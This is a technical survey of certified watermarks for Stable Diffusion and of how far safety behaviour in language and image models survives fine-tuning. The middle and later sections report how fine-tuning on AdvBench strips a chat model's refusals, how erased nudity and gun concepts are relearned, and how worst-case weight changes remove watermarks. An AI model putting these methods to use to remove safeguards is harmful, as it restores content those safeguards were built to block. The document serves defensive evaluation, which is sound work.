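The amount of computation was another obstacle to reusing the methods for classifiers. The first certified classifier watermark needed 2,000 gradients from noisy copies of the model for every batch of trigger images, which would be too much computation for Stable Diffusion's UNet. Qi and colleagues also point out that a diffusion model is harder to keep working under noise, because it has to be accurate over a broad region of possible images and not only near the boundaries between classes.

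### Earlier watermarks for Stable Diffusion

*A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Pang et al., 2023) describes the simplest earlier approach, WatermarkDM, in which the owner fine-tunes the model until the meaningless prompt "[V]" produces one chosen image, such as a QR code. Training on that pair alone soon ruined the model's other images, so the method adds a penalty λ‖θ − θ̂‖₁ on the distance from the original weights θ̂. If λ was too small, the other images still got worse, and if it was too large, the model never learned the QR code.

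Zhao and colleagues also added noise to the weights of smaller diffusion models that hide a 64-bit string in every image. They tested only random damage, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.015, and could still read the string after image quality had dropped.

*SleeperMark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) hides a 48-bit message in ordinary-looking pictures. The message appears only when the prompt starts with an odd string of symbols around the letter Z. Training aims to make the model add a fixed, faint pattern to the finished image when the prompt has the string, and produce the same image as before when it doesn't. A separate decoder reads the bits. Random bits match at least 41 of the 48 about three times in ten million, so requiring 41 matches keeps the false-positive rate below one in a million.

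SleeperMark survives fine-tuning much better than WatermarkDM. In tests by Wang and colleagues, 1,000 steps of DreamBooth left the watermark detectable in 93% of SleeperMark's images and 21% of WatermarkDM's. The supplement to the conference version, *SleeperMark* (2025), hypothesizes that WatermarkDM trains its one picture into the model as an ordinary concept, so the picture competes with whatever the model learns next, whereas SleeperMark's pattern does not depend on what an image shows.

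Neither method has a certificate, and Qi and colleagues found weaknesses in both. The trigger prompts are easy to spot because they are strange. Qi and colleagues used GPT-2, an old language model, to score how surprising each word of a prompt was in context, and both triggers scored above 95% on their scale of suspicion. Deliberate weight changes were also far more damaging than random ones. SleeperMark's detection rate dropped noticeably when the weights were changed by a magnitude of 0.009 in a random direction, but a change of only 0.0003 was enough in the worst direction they could find.

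### A diffusion model as the detector

A diffusion model can label images without any extra training. Take a finished picture, add noise to it, and run the network twice to predict that noise, once with the caption "a photo of a cat" and once with "a photo of a dog". The caption that fits the picture usually gives the better prediction. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned this into a working classifier. Let x_t be the picture x after noising to step t, and φ the classifier's weights. The error for caption c is

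E(x, c) = average over t and ε of ‖ε − ε_φ(x_t, c, t)‖²

and the probability of each caption is

p_φ(c | x) = exp(−E(x, c)) / Σ exp(−E(x, c′))

where the sum runs over all the captions c′ on offer. The error varies wildly from one noise draw to the next, but the difference between two captions is much steadier, so Li and colleagues use the same draws for every caption. The method is slow when there are many captions. Labelling one ImageNet picture takes about 1,000 seconds with a thousand classes, even after dropping the unlikely ones early.

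Qi and colleagues need only two captions, the cat and the dog. Their classifier is a frozen copy of the model from before watermarking. An owner releasing a new model would have to keep this copy private, but in the main experiments it was Stable Diffusion v1.4, which anyone can download.

### Training the watermark

The watermark is a slight lean towards "dog" in the model's pictures of cats. The owner picks a target q* that gives 45% to "cat" and 55% to "dog", and trains the generator until the frozen classifier returns roughly those probabilities for pictures made with the cat prompt. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

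L_KL = E[ Σ q*(c) · ln( q*(c) / p_φ(c | x) ) ]

A picture that the classifier rates 90% cat has a loss of 0.63. The loss falls to zero at the target and rises to 0.41 for a picture rated 90% dog, so training does not reward turning the cat into a dog. The pictures still look like cats to people.

A second loss keeps them close to the original model's pictures. It is one minus the MS-SSIM, a similarity score that compares brightness, contrast and structure at several scales:

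L = L_KL + ω_t · E[ 1 − MS-SSIM(x_θ, x_φ) ]

Here x_θ comes from the model being trained, x_φ comes from the frozen model, and ω_t sets the balance. Qi and colleagues found that raising the target above 55% hardly improved detection but changed the images more.

The prompt is ordinary, so an attacker has no odd string to find. The suspicion score was 12.5% for prompts and 1.6% for images. The image score compares pictures made with and without the trigger.

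As with the classifier watermarks, each training step averages gradients over several noisy copies. Early in training, noisy copies of a pretrained model give nearly the same gradient, so averaging many of them wastes computation. The number of copies at step t therefore starts at one and doubles every T_g steps until it reaches a maximum:

m_t = min( m_max, ⌊2^(t/T_g)⌋ )

If the maximum is 32 copies, reaching it through five doublings takes about a quarter of the compute needed to use 32 copies at every step. The weight ω_t doubles on the same schedule. On four A100 GPUs, the schedule cut training time by 76.6%, from 9.4 hours to 2.2. On the same hardware, WatermarkDM took 3.2 hours and SleeperMark took 13.7.

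### How much noise each layer gets

Classifier watermarks used the same noise level for every weight. Qi and colleagues add more noise to the layers that fine-tuning changes most. To find these layers, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on six datasets for 5,000 steps each and ranked the layers (any named block of weights or biases) by how much they changed. About 79% of the layers kept a similar rank across datasets. Many of the layers that changed most were normalisation weights in the upsampling half of the UNet. Biases and the weights that process the diffusion timestep changed least.

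They measure a layer's movement per weight, δ̄_l = ‖δ^l‖₂/√d_l, where δ^l is the change in layer l and d_l is its number of weights. Dividing this by the average over all layers gives the layer fine-tuning sensitivity, LFS(l). Proposition 4.6 then sets the noise level for each layer:

σ_l = σ_u · LFS(l) · √( Σ d_j / Σ d_j LFS(j)² )

The square root keeps the mean squared length of the whole noise vector the same as with uniform noise of level σ_u, which is 0.01 in the experiments. For a network with two layers, the calculation might look like this:

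| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 900 | 100 |
| Movement per weight in fine-tuning | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| LFS | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Noise level σ_l | 0.0075 | 0.0224 |

The certificate then measures a weight change in units of each layer's own noise:

‖δ‖_σ = √( Σ ‖δ^l‖₂² / σ_l² )

The certified region becomes an ellipsoid, longer in the layers with more noise and shorter in those with less. In the example, compared with uniform noise, layer B gets 2.24 times the protection and layer A gets about 75%.

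Qi and colleagues say that layer-adaptive noise enlarges the region they can certify. Any gain must come from the model keeping its watermark more reliably under this noise than under uniform noise, because the geometry alone does not enlarge the region. A fine-tuning change with the proportions in the table has a length of 0.03 in each layer, or 0.042 in total. Measured in noise standard deviations, its size is 4.24 under uniform noise and √((0.03/0.00745)² + (0.03/0.02236)²) = 4.24 under layer-adaptive noise. Substituting the formula for σ_l into the norm shows that the two sizes are equal for any change with exactly these proportions. For a fixed noise budget, a ball also has a larger volume than any of these ellipsoids.

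An attacker who knows the method can also ignore the typical profile and put the whole change into layers with little noise, where the certified distance is shortest.

### Testing a suspect model

A trusted authority obtains the suspect model's weights and makes M noisy copies. It generates N pictures of cats from each copy and runs the private classifier on them. The share labelled "dog" is the watermark robustness (WR). The same share for an unwatermarked model under the same noise is the reference probability (RP). The paper's formula uses one symbol for both the prompt and the label being counted, but its measurements make sense only if the label counted is the planted one, "dog". For Stable Diffusion v1.4, WR was 1.000 and RP was 0.125.

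The authority then has to decide whether WR is convincingly larger than RP. Theorem 4.8 starts from a paired t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, and assumes a known upper bound ζ on RP. It confirms ownership when

√(MN) · (WR − ζ) > t_α · √( WR(1 − WR) + ζ(1 − ζ) )

where t_α is the cutoff for the chosen false-positive rate α, here 5%. Solving for WR gives a threshold τ that depends only on M, N, ζ and α. With 100 copies, 100 pictures from each and ζ = 0.125, τ is 0.133. The threshold that Qi and colleagues report is 0.426, so most of the margin must come from a more cautious ζ or a smaller sample.

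This part of the theory is approximate because the formula treats all MN results as independent, although pictures from one copy share the same weight noise. If each copy's pictures either all passed or all failed, 10,000 results from 100 copies would contain no more information than 100 independent results. The true standard error would then be ten times what the formula assumes, and the authority would accuse innocent owners more than 5% of the time.

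The choice of ζ is a bigger problem. The t-test can show that two models give different rates, but unrelated models may differ too. When Qi and colleagues tested SDXL, a larger model without the watermark, its WR was 0.312, below the 0.426 threshold, so it was correctly not flagged. But a larger sample brings τ down towards ζ, and if ζ reflects only a reference model with a rate of 0.125, a large enough sample would cause SDXL to be wrongly identified as a stolen copy. To prevent this, ζ has to cover every unrelated model that the authority might test, and nobody can prove such a bound by sampling one reference model.

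SDXL's exact rate is uncertain. In another test, which used SDXL as the reference, the reported gap between WR and RP was 0.891. Since WR cannot exceed 1, this implies a rate of at most 0.109 for SDXL, and Qi and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The results are more consistent for models closely related to the protected one. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.3, v1.4 and v1.5 on three datasets without a watermark, and all nine models scored between 0.10 and 0.13.

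### The certified radius

Theorem 4.9 gives the largest weight change for which the expected WR must stay above τ. It uses the sum over score levels from the earlier section on the Gaussian bound, an approach that Qi and colleagues take from *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). Here P_j is a lower confidence limit on the probability that a noisy copy yields the planted label in at least a share s_j of its pictures, and the guarantee holds for every radius R̄ that satisfies

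Σ (s_j − s_{j−1}) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(P_j) − R̄/k ) > τ

The factor k multiplies every layer's noise level, so k = 1.2 means 20% more noise. Qi and colleagues use 100 score levels and search for the largest R̄ that satisfies the condition. They prove that the condition is tight, meaning that if it does not hold, some classifier fits all the measured P_j and still fails the test.

The theorem doesn't require the classifier to be secret. Even an attacker with a copy cannot push the expected WR below τ while the weights stay inside the certified region. But to verify the watermark, the authority must have the weights, add the specified noise and use the original classifier. The false-positive rate depends on ζ and the approximate t-test, and the theorem doesn't make either more reliable.

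FID measures how far a set of generated pictures is from real ones, and lower is better. Stable Diffusion v1.4 scored 25.23 without the watermark.

| k | Noise | Radius R̄ | As an ℓ2 length | Verification success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Layer-adaptive | 1.48 | 0.0148 | 1.000 | 25.91 |
| 1.0 | Uniform | 0.81 | 0.0081 | 0.812 | 27.48 |
| 1.2 | Layer-adaptive | 1.68 | 0.0168 | 0.938 | 26.54 |
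| 1.2 | Uniform | 0.45 | 0.0045 | 0.647 | 26.33 |
| 1.4 | Layer-adaptive | 1.428 | 0.0143 | 0.847 | 26.96 |
| 1.4 | Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0.385 | 25.82 |

The radius of 1.48 is in different units from the radii near 1 for classifiers, so the similar numbers do not mean that the two guarantees are about equally strong. Definition A.2 in the paper's appendix states R̄ in multiples of the base noise level, so under uniform noise of 0.01, a radius of 1.48 is an ℓ2 distance of 0.0148. The layer-adaptive ellipsoid has no single radius, but by the calculation in the two-layer example, it has the same length of 0.0148 along the typical fine-tuning profile. The largest ball that fits inside the ellipsoid is smaller, with a radius of 1.48 times the lowest σ_l, which Qi and colleagues do not report.

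The watermark's guarantee covers attackers who move the weights by a Euclidean distance of no more than about 0.015. Spread evenly over 860 million weights, that is a change of about 0.0000005 to each. In their summary for general readers, Qi and colleagues describe the guarantee as holding "even against attackers who actively try to remove it", which is true only of attackers who stay within this limit.

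More noise did not always give a larger radius. The three layer-adaptive radii are 1.48, 1.40 and 1.02 when divided by k, so the watermark became less reliable as the noise grew. The extra noise outweighed this loss of reliability at k = 1.2 but not at k = 1.4.

The number of noisy copies may also limit the radius. Qi and colleagues obtain the P_j from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which covers all score levels at once but subtracts the same margin from each. With 100 copies and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.12. Even if every copy were perfect, the largest certifiable radius at τ = 0.426 would be about 1.35, compared with about 2.07 under the tighter bound for pass-or-fail results. If Qi and colleagues certified with about 100 copies, the watermark at k = 1.0 may be stronger than its radius suggests, although a radius of 2.07 would still be only 0.02 in ℓ2 length.

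The advantage over uniform noise is large, but the comparison changes both the noise and the certificate. The radii for uniform noise come from the majority-vote formula for classifiers, not from Theorem 4.9. At k = 1.2, for example, the radius is 1.2 × Φ⁻¹(0.647) = 0.45. That formula requires the vote to stay above one half, while Cert-LAS may only have to stay above a threshold such as 0.426. The difference in verification success is better evidence for the layer-adaptive noise because it doesn't depend on the certificate. With uniform noise, the model largely failed to learn the watermark at k = 1.4.

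Image quality fell only slightly. At k = 1.0, the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell from 31.22 to 31.13, and the FID was close to SleeperMark's 25.85. The FID is the same whether or not the check uses noise, so it was evidently measured on the plain model that customers would run, not on the noisy copies.

### Fine-tuning and deliberate attacks

Qi and colleagues also tested changes far larger than the certified radius, using a different check. For each picture, they repeatedly compared the classifier's confidence for the suspect model with its confidence for a clean one, and counted how often the difference went the expected way. They counted a picture as detected if the result would have a chance of less than one in a million were both directions equally likely. Twenty out of twenty meets this threshold.

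This check detects much smaller shifts than one based on labels, such as the difference between probabilities of 0.5001 and 0.4999, but Theorem 4.9 does not cover it. The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that an innocent model has no consistent bias in either direction compared with the clean one. An unrelated model, or one fine-tuned on pictures of animals, might have such a bias towards "dog".

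The table gives the share of images in which the check found each watermark. In the last four rows, the attacker searched for the most damaging weight change of a given ℓ2 length.

| Change to Stable Diffusion v1.4 | WatermarkDM | SleeperMark | Cert-LAS without noise | Cert-LAS with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 640, 2,000 steps | 0% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| DreamBooth, 1,000 steps | 20.9% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
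| Custom Diffusion, 500 steps | 0% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning on cartoons, 2,000 steps | 0% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Full fine-tuning on art, 2,000 steps | 0% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Attack of length 0.2 | 78.1% | 99.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Attack of length 0.4 | 0% | 86.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Attack of length 0.6 | 0% | 6.0% | 0% | 98.4% |
| Attack of length 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96.5% |

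None of these results follows from the certificate, because the shortest attack is more than 13 times the certified length and the longest is 54 times. Under ordinary fine-tuning, Cert-LAS did about as well as SleeperMark, with or without noise, so smoothing made little practical difference there.

Under deliberate attack, the watermark depended on the noise in the check. Without that noise, it failed at every length tested, including 0.2, where even WatermarkDM mostly survived. This is probably because the watermark is slight. It moves the classifier's probability for "dog" only to about 55%, so a well-aimed change has little to undo.

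The success with noise is impressive but may overstate the protection. According to the appendix, the attacker trained the model until the frozen classifier correctly labeled its cat images. The description doesn't mention adding noise to the weights during the attack. A change tuned to one exact set of weights may stop working once the authority adds a noise vector of length 293. An attacker who expects a smoothed check would also average over noisy copies during the attack, which would be a harder test.

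After an attack of length 0.8, the certified, label-based measure had a success rate of about 0.67, compared with 0.965 for the confidence-based check. If the threshold of 0.426 applied, the owner's claim would still succeed, but by a smaller margin. Increasing the number of noisy copies from ten to a thousand hardly changed the estimate, which went from 0.676 to 0.670, but it raised the time needed from 14 minutes to 22 hours.

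### Other models, classifiers and compressed copies

Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning tests on SDXL and on Sana-1.6B, which uses a transformer instead of a UNet. In each model, fine-tuning tended to change the same layers most, whichever dataset was used. After 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on four datasets, the check still found the watermark in at least 98.8% of images. After LoRA, DreamBooth or Custom Diffusion, it found the watermark in at least 99.8%. They give no certified radius for either model, and their certified results cover only Stable Diffusion v1.4.

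Before any attack, the watermark worked as well with ships and trucks as it did with cats and dogs, and it worked equally well with other wordings of the prompt and with ten classes instead of two.

The private classifier matters much more. When the authority swapped it for another model at verification, the watermark disappeared. Even with a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 as the substitute, WR fell to between 0.004 and 0.048. An outsider with a different classifier therefore can't claim the model, but neither can an owner who loses the original. Qi and colleagues suggest that several owners could keep their watermarks apart by using different classifiers or class pairs, but they leave verification among many owners as an open problem.

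The watermark also survived compression until image quality dropped. Rounding the weights to 8 bits left the success rate at 1.000, as did moderate pruning, which deletes part of the network. Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered the success rate markedly, but it also changed the images so much that the model was no longer useful.

When the authority can only send prompts to the suspect model, Cert-LAS becomes an ordinary watermark without a guarantee. Qi and colleagues call this version highly effective in practice because it survives fine-tuning, but it failed against every deliberate attack in the table.

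## Whether safety behaviour can be certified under fine-tuning

The Gaussian bound applies to any score between 0 and 1, not just watermark scores. An owner could measure how often a model behaves safely under weight noise and use the same formula to bound how far fine-tuning can lower that rate. Chen and colleagues did this for language models, whose safety behaviour consists largely of refusing harmful requests. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent for an image generator, but the calculation is easy to adapt.

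### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues moved a model's weights away from their original values in a straight line and recorded how its test scores changed. To test safety, they used AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe. Other tests covered general knowledge, mathematics and coding. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model with about 7 billion weights.

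The scores stayed flat for some distance in random directions and then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the flat region a basin. At a noise level of σ = 0.01, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left the AdvBench score exactly unchanged. Noisy copies of the model all refused a request for help with hacking, though they worded their refusals differently.

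The width of this basin is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. In one table, the safety score stays constant only up to a noise level of 0.001, and the coding score has fallen to zero by 0.006.

Chen and colleagues then used gradients to search for the most damaging direction, allowing changes of up to the same length as the random ones. Every score, including safety, was already at its worst at the smallest step they plotted.

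Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version behaved much like a random one. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, gave a narrower basin. Ten steps of fine-tuning on AdvBench itself gave a direction along which the model quickly lost its safety behaviour but kept its abilities in mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

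A fourth case is more worrying for an owner who wants to screen customers' data. Chen and colleagues followed the direction of fine-tuning on computer code with hidden security flaws. The safety basin was much narrower there than for fine-tuning on secure code, but the general-knowledge basin was about equally wide, so an owner who checked only that the model still worked would have missed the difference in safety.

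Random tests miss the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights, as they would with the Stable Diffusion watermark. The AdvBench fine-tuning moved the weights by 0.071. At σ = 0.01, fewer than one in a trillion noisy copies would move that far in the same direction.

### What the guarantee for language models covers

Theorem 4.3 in the paper applies the lower Gaussian bound to a benchmark score instead of the watermark score. It holds for every fine-tuning method and every dataset, including AdvBench. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and a smoothed safety score of at least 0.9. The guaranteed minimum score is then 0.61 after a parameter change of length 0.003, and it falls below 0.5 at a length of 0.0038.

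They compared the guarantee with the distances that real fine-tuning covers:

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed radius, as they report it | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Difference between the base model and the chat model | 26 |
| Difference between the chat model and its long-context version | 152 |
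| Typical length of the noise at σ = 0.003 | 251 |

No fine-tuning run in the table stays within the guaranteed radius. With σ = 0.003 and a starting score of 0.9, the guaranteed score at a distance of 0.01 is only about 2%, so even 0.01 is a generous radius. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that common fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region, and explain that the guarantee has to allow for the worst direction of parameter change, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't follow.

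They also argue that benign fine-tuning, on data similar to the original training data, preserves a model's abilities as long as the model stays inside the basin, whose size they give as 251. They don't extend this to harmful data, and staying inside the basin doesn't protect against it. The AdvBench run moved the model less than a thirtieth of one percent of that distance, in a direction where safety collapses. The basin describes the effect of random changes, and fine-tuning on harmful examples doesn't change the model at random.

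### Training with noise to widen the basin

The certified radius is proportional to σ, so a model that tolerates more noise can be certified to a larger radius. Chen and colleagues tried to train models to tolerate more noise with a Gaussian-augmented optimizer, which adds fresh noise to the weights before each gradient calculation and applies the resulting gradient to the noise-free weights. They used it to train a small GPT-2 model with 127 million weights from scratch at σ = 0.01, then fine-tuned the model on other data with an ordinary optimizer.

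Noise training roughly doubled the amount of noise the model could tolerate. It also reduced forgetting, measured by the loss on the original training text, where lower is better. Both models were fine-tuned on C4, a collection of web pages. Once the weights had moved by about 1.1, the loss had risen from 3.05 to 4.90 in the ordinary model and from 3.11 to 3.37 in the noise-trained one. The noise-trained model learned new material about as fast as the ordinary one, so it had not simply become harder to train.

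Chen and colleagues conclude that the damage from random noise is an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning. Their own figures contradict this for changes of equal length. In the ordinary model, noise of length 56 raised the loss by 0.02, while fine-tuning on C4 raised it by 0.46 after moving the weights by only 0.56. The results support the weaker claim that models which tolerate noise better tend to forget less. An exception is sharpness-aware minimization, a rival method that trains against an approximate worst-case change and needed twice the computation. Training with it led to less tolerance of noise but also less forgetting over short distances.

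Doubling σ is not nearly enough for the safety guarantee. Keeping a smoothed score of 0.9 from falling below one half after a change of 0.071 would require a σ of about 0.055, 18 times the value Chen and colleagues used for Qwen2.5-7B. In addition, the GPT-2 experiments measured forgetting of ordinary text rather than refusals.

Larger models may be easier to certify. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, had almost no basin, and the 32-billion version's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's. This goes against the rough single-layer estimate, in which the tolerable noise per weight shrinks as a network grows. However, that estimate does not account for training, and larger models may learn more redundant solutions. Chen and colleagues found similar basins in models that take images as input and answer in text, but did not test any that generate images.

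They suggest that in very large models the basin might eventually contain all useful fine-tuning. They concede that the basins of current models are not yet that wide, and that developers who can't widen them enough will also need other safety methods. An attacker who controls the weights could still keep fine-tuning until the model leaves the basin.

### A bound on forbidden images

Suppose an owner has erased sexual content from an image generator and wants to know what fine-tuning could bring back. The owner fixes a set of prompts and a detector. For each trial, the owner draws fresh weight noise, picks a prompt at random, generates one image and records whether the detector fires. The smoothed score S(θ) is the probability that it does, and the upper half of the Gaussian bound gives

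S(θ + δ) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(S(θ)) + ‖δ‖₂/σ )

If the smoothed rate is 0.1%, Φ⁻¹(0.001) is −3.09, so a change of length σ can raise the rate to at most Φ(−3.09 + 1) = Φ(−2.09), or 1.8%. The table shows how this bound depends on the starting rate, and how many images the owner would have to generate without a detection to establish that rate with 99.9% confidence.

| Smoothed rate before fine-tuning | Images needed | Limit at σ | Limit at 2σ | Limit at 3σ |
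|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 690 | 9% | 37% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 6,900 | 1.8% | 14% | 46% |
| 0.01% | 69,000 | 0.3% | 4% | 24% |

The testing is practical, since 6,900 images at two seconds each take under four hours on one processor. The difficulty is that the bound is only useful for small weight changes. If the owner wants the rate to stay below 1% after starting from 0.1%, the weights may move by at most 0.76σ. With the noise level of 0.01 from the Stable Diffusion watermark, that is 0.0076, while the first step of ordinary full fine-tuning can have a length of about 0.15. At that distance, the bound can't rule out forbidden images on practically every prompt, though it doesn't predict them.

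Safety also needs a stricter test than a watermark does. A watermark's owner chooses the prompt that reveals it, but a user looking for forbidden images will try many prompts. An average rate of 0.1% forbidden images over a thousand prompts could mean that one prompt produces a forbidden image every time.

A model can also look safe because it is broken. If the noise is strong enough to turn every picture into grey static, the detector flags nothing, S(θ) is zero, and the bound stays at zero for parameter changes of any length. The owner therefore has to report the noisy copies' image quality alongside the certificate. This quality matters more than it does for a watermark, because the safety bound applies to the noisy model itself, so people would have to use that model.

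What a certificate covers also depends on how the detector defines nudity. In their tests of concept erasure, Li and colleagues counted an image as a failure if a detector found any of nine exposed body parts, including feet and armpits. A certificate based on that detector would cover a much broader category than what most people call nudity, but it would not cover explicit images that the detector failed to recognise.

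### How quickly erased concepts return

Without a certificate, the evidence comes from fine-tuning erased models and checking what they generate. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 models on four pictures of a dog for 200 steps. The table gives the share of prompts that produced nudity, first for fixed prompts and then for prompts that an automated search optimised to defeat the erasure.

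| Erasure method | Fixed prompts, before | Fixed prompts, after | Optimised prompts, before | Optimised prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 86% | 89% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 12% | 77% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 38% | 38% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 14% | 26% |

ESD retrains the network to steer away from a concept, and UCE rewrites attention weights with a formula. Co-Erasing, which uses example images as well as text, looked best or nearly best before fine-tuning on dog pictures but lost most of its advantage afterwards. Testing only the released model would therefore have given a misleading ranking.

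SHACE, Li and colleagues' own method, leaves 30 of the model's attention heads untouched during erasure. Attention heads are parallel units through which the prompt influences the picture. To choose the 30, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the original model in several ways and identified the heads whose outputs changed least. They reasoned that fine-tuning tends to preserve these heads, so an erasure that depends on altering them would be fragile.

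Their results only partly support this explanation. When they erased guns without protecting any heads, the dog pictures raised the rate of gun images from 0% to 34%. Protecting the 30 most stable heads limited the rise to 6 percentage points, but protecting 30 random heads limited it to 2, and protecting the 30 least stable limited it to 4. Protecting the stable heads gave much lower rates under optimised prompts, though mostly because the erasure was stronger to begin with. Restricting which weights the erasure may change seems to matter more for its persistence than choosing the right heads to protect.

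Deliberate relearning is much more effective than accidental fine-tuning. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion v1.4, including churches and golf balls, and then fine-tuned the models to bring them back. They measured how often an image classifier recognised the requested object:

| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After one kind of relearning | After another kind |
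|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

In a timing test on one of the objects, relearning took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that these methods suppress a concept without removing the model's ability to draw it. The speed supports this conclusion, since a model that had lost the concept should need far more training. But a model can also learn to draw an unfamiliar dog from a few pictures, so quick learning alone doesn't prove that the model kept its old knowledge.

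*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) used LoRA to restore Van Gogh's style to six models from which it had been erased. For the paper's own erasure method, the share of images without the style fell from 99% to 6.5% after 50 training steps and to 0% after 100. Four other methods ended between 1.5% and 18.5%.

The sixth, AdvUnlearn, still kept the style out of 72.5% of images. Liu and Zhang class it as a method that edits the text encoder, but the LoRA training in this test changed only the UNet, so the result may depend on which part of the model the testers trained.

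### Training against simulated fine-tuning

ResAlign, the method that changed least in the dog test, comes from Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*. Ordinary erasure makes the model safe at its current weights. ResAlign also penalises the harm that fine-tuning would bring back. It minimises

L_harm(θ) + α · R(θ) + β · [ L_harm(θ_FT) − L_harm(θ) ]

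where θ_FT is the model after simulated fine-tuning and R measures how far the model's predictions on harmless prompts have moved from the original's. L_harm is the negative of the usual denoising loss on harmful images, so minimising it makes the model bad at drawing them. The constants α and β set the balance.

The difficulty is working out how a change to θ affects θ_FT, which is the result of many training steps. Following every step back would take too much memory. ResAlign instead treats the fine-tuned model as the solution of one problem:

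θ_FT = the θ′ that minimises L_FT(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖₂²/(2γ)

L_FT is the fine-tuning loss. The second term keeps the solution close to the starting point, as a short training run would. At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero, and differentiating that condition gives a linear equation for the effect of θ on the final harm. ResAlign solves this equation approximately, using only the fine-tuned weights. During training, it varies the simulated dataset, fine-tuning method and settings so that the model's resistance isn't limited to one combination of them.

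The minimum value of this expression is called the Moreau envelope of L_FT. ResAlign is not a form of parameter smoothing, although mathematicians use Moreau envelopes to smooth functions. Parameter smoothing averages the score over Gaussian noise in the weights, whereas the envelope takes the best nearby value, with a penalty for distance. ResAlign also applies the envelope to the fine-tuning loss, to predict where the weights will go, and then measures harm only at that predicted point. Because it doesn't average harm over noise and L_harm has no lower limit, it doesn't fit a bound that requires a score between 0 and 1.

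A Moreau envelope of a safety score s would give a certificate in principle. Define

e(θ) = the minimum over θ′ of [ s(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖₂²/(2γ) ]

Since e(θ) is the minimum over all θ′, it can't exceed the value at θ′ = θ + δ, and therefore

s(θ + δ) ≥ e(θ) − ‖δ‖₂²/(2γ)

This would even cover the plain model, without added noise, but it requires the true minimum over all possible weights. Gradient descent finds a low value, but the guarantee is false if a lower one exists. Random sampling can estimate a Gaussian average with a known error, but no comparable method exists for the minimum.

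In the dog test, ResAlign's nudity rate on fixed prompts stayed between 12% and 14% under DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion. The gun rate was less stable, rising from 36% to 56% after DreamBooth with optimised prompts. Li, Gu and colleagues report that ResAlign remains effective when some of the fine-tuning data is harmful, but this result covers only the attacks they tried.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *PATRONUS*, address harmful fine-tuning more directly. Their method has two parts:

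1. They retrain the image decoder, which turns the finished latent into pixels, so that it produces an almost blank picture when the latent represents sexual content. The filter is then part of the decoder's weights and an attacker can't remove it by deleting a line of code.
2. They train both the decoder and the UNet against a simulated attacker. In each round, they fine-tune a temporary copy on unsafe images for 20 steps, measure how well it has relearned them after each step, and change the real model so that the copy would have done worse. They draw the attacker's optimizer, learning rate and batch size at random from 56 combinations, and train on harmless images at the same time to preserve quality.

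They then fine-tuned the UNet on 200 unsafe images and used the CLIP score to measure how well the generated images matched unsafe prompts. A black image scores about 15.7. Patronus stayed at about 17.5, while ESD reached 32.5 after one step and another erasure method, SafeGen, reached 34.2 after ten. On harmless prompts, Patronus's image quality was close to the original model's.

Patronus withstood attacks with fewer than 2,000 images and 500 steps. Beyond that, it occasionally produced unsafe images. These limits are about ten times the data and 25 times the steps for the older methods. Patronus also lasted far longer than the 20 steps in each simulated attack, so its resistance generalised to some extent.

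The limit of 500 steps resembles the certificate Rosati and colleagues define, a lower bound on the number of updates an attacker needs. But Li, Pang and colleagues found this limit by running attacks, so a better attack could lower it. With Stable Diffusion v1.4, an attacker wouldn't need to fine-tune, because the original weights are already public. Such defences matter mainly for models whose developers never release the unprotected version.

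GIFT, the similar defence from Abdalla and colleagues, also rests on experiments and not on a proven limit.

The method in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) supposedly guarantees that later fine-tuning cannot undo an erasure. It records the signals that permitted concepts produce in each layer and removes the main directions of those signals from its weight updates. In a linear layer, a plain gradient step changes the weights only along the input signals that the training images produce. Fine-tuning on images whose signals stay within the recorded directions would therefore leave the erasure intact.

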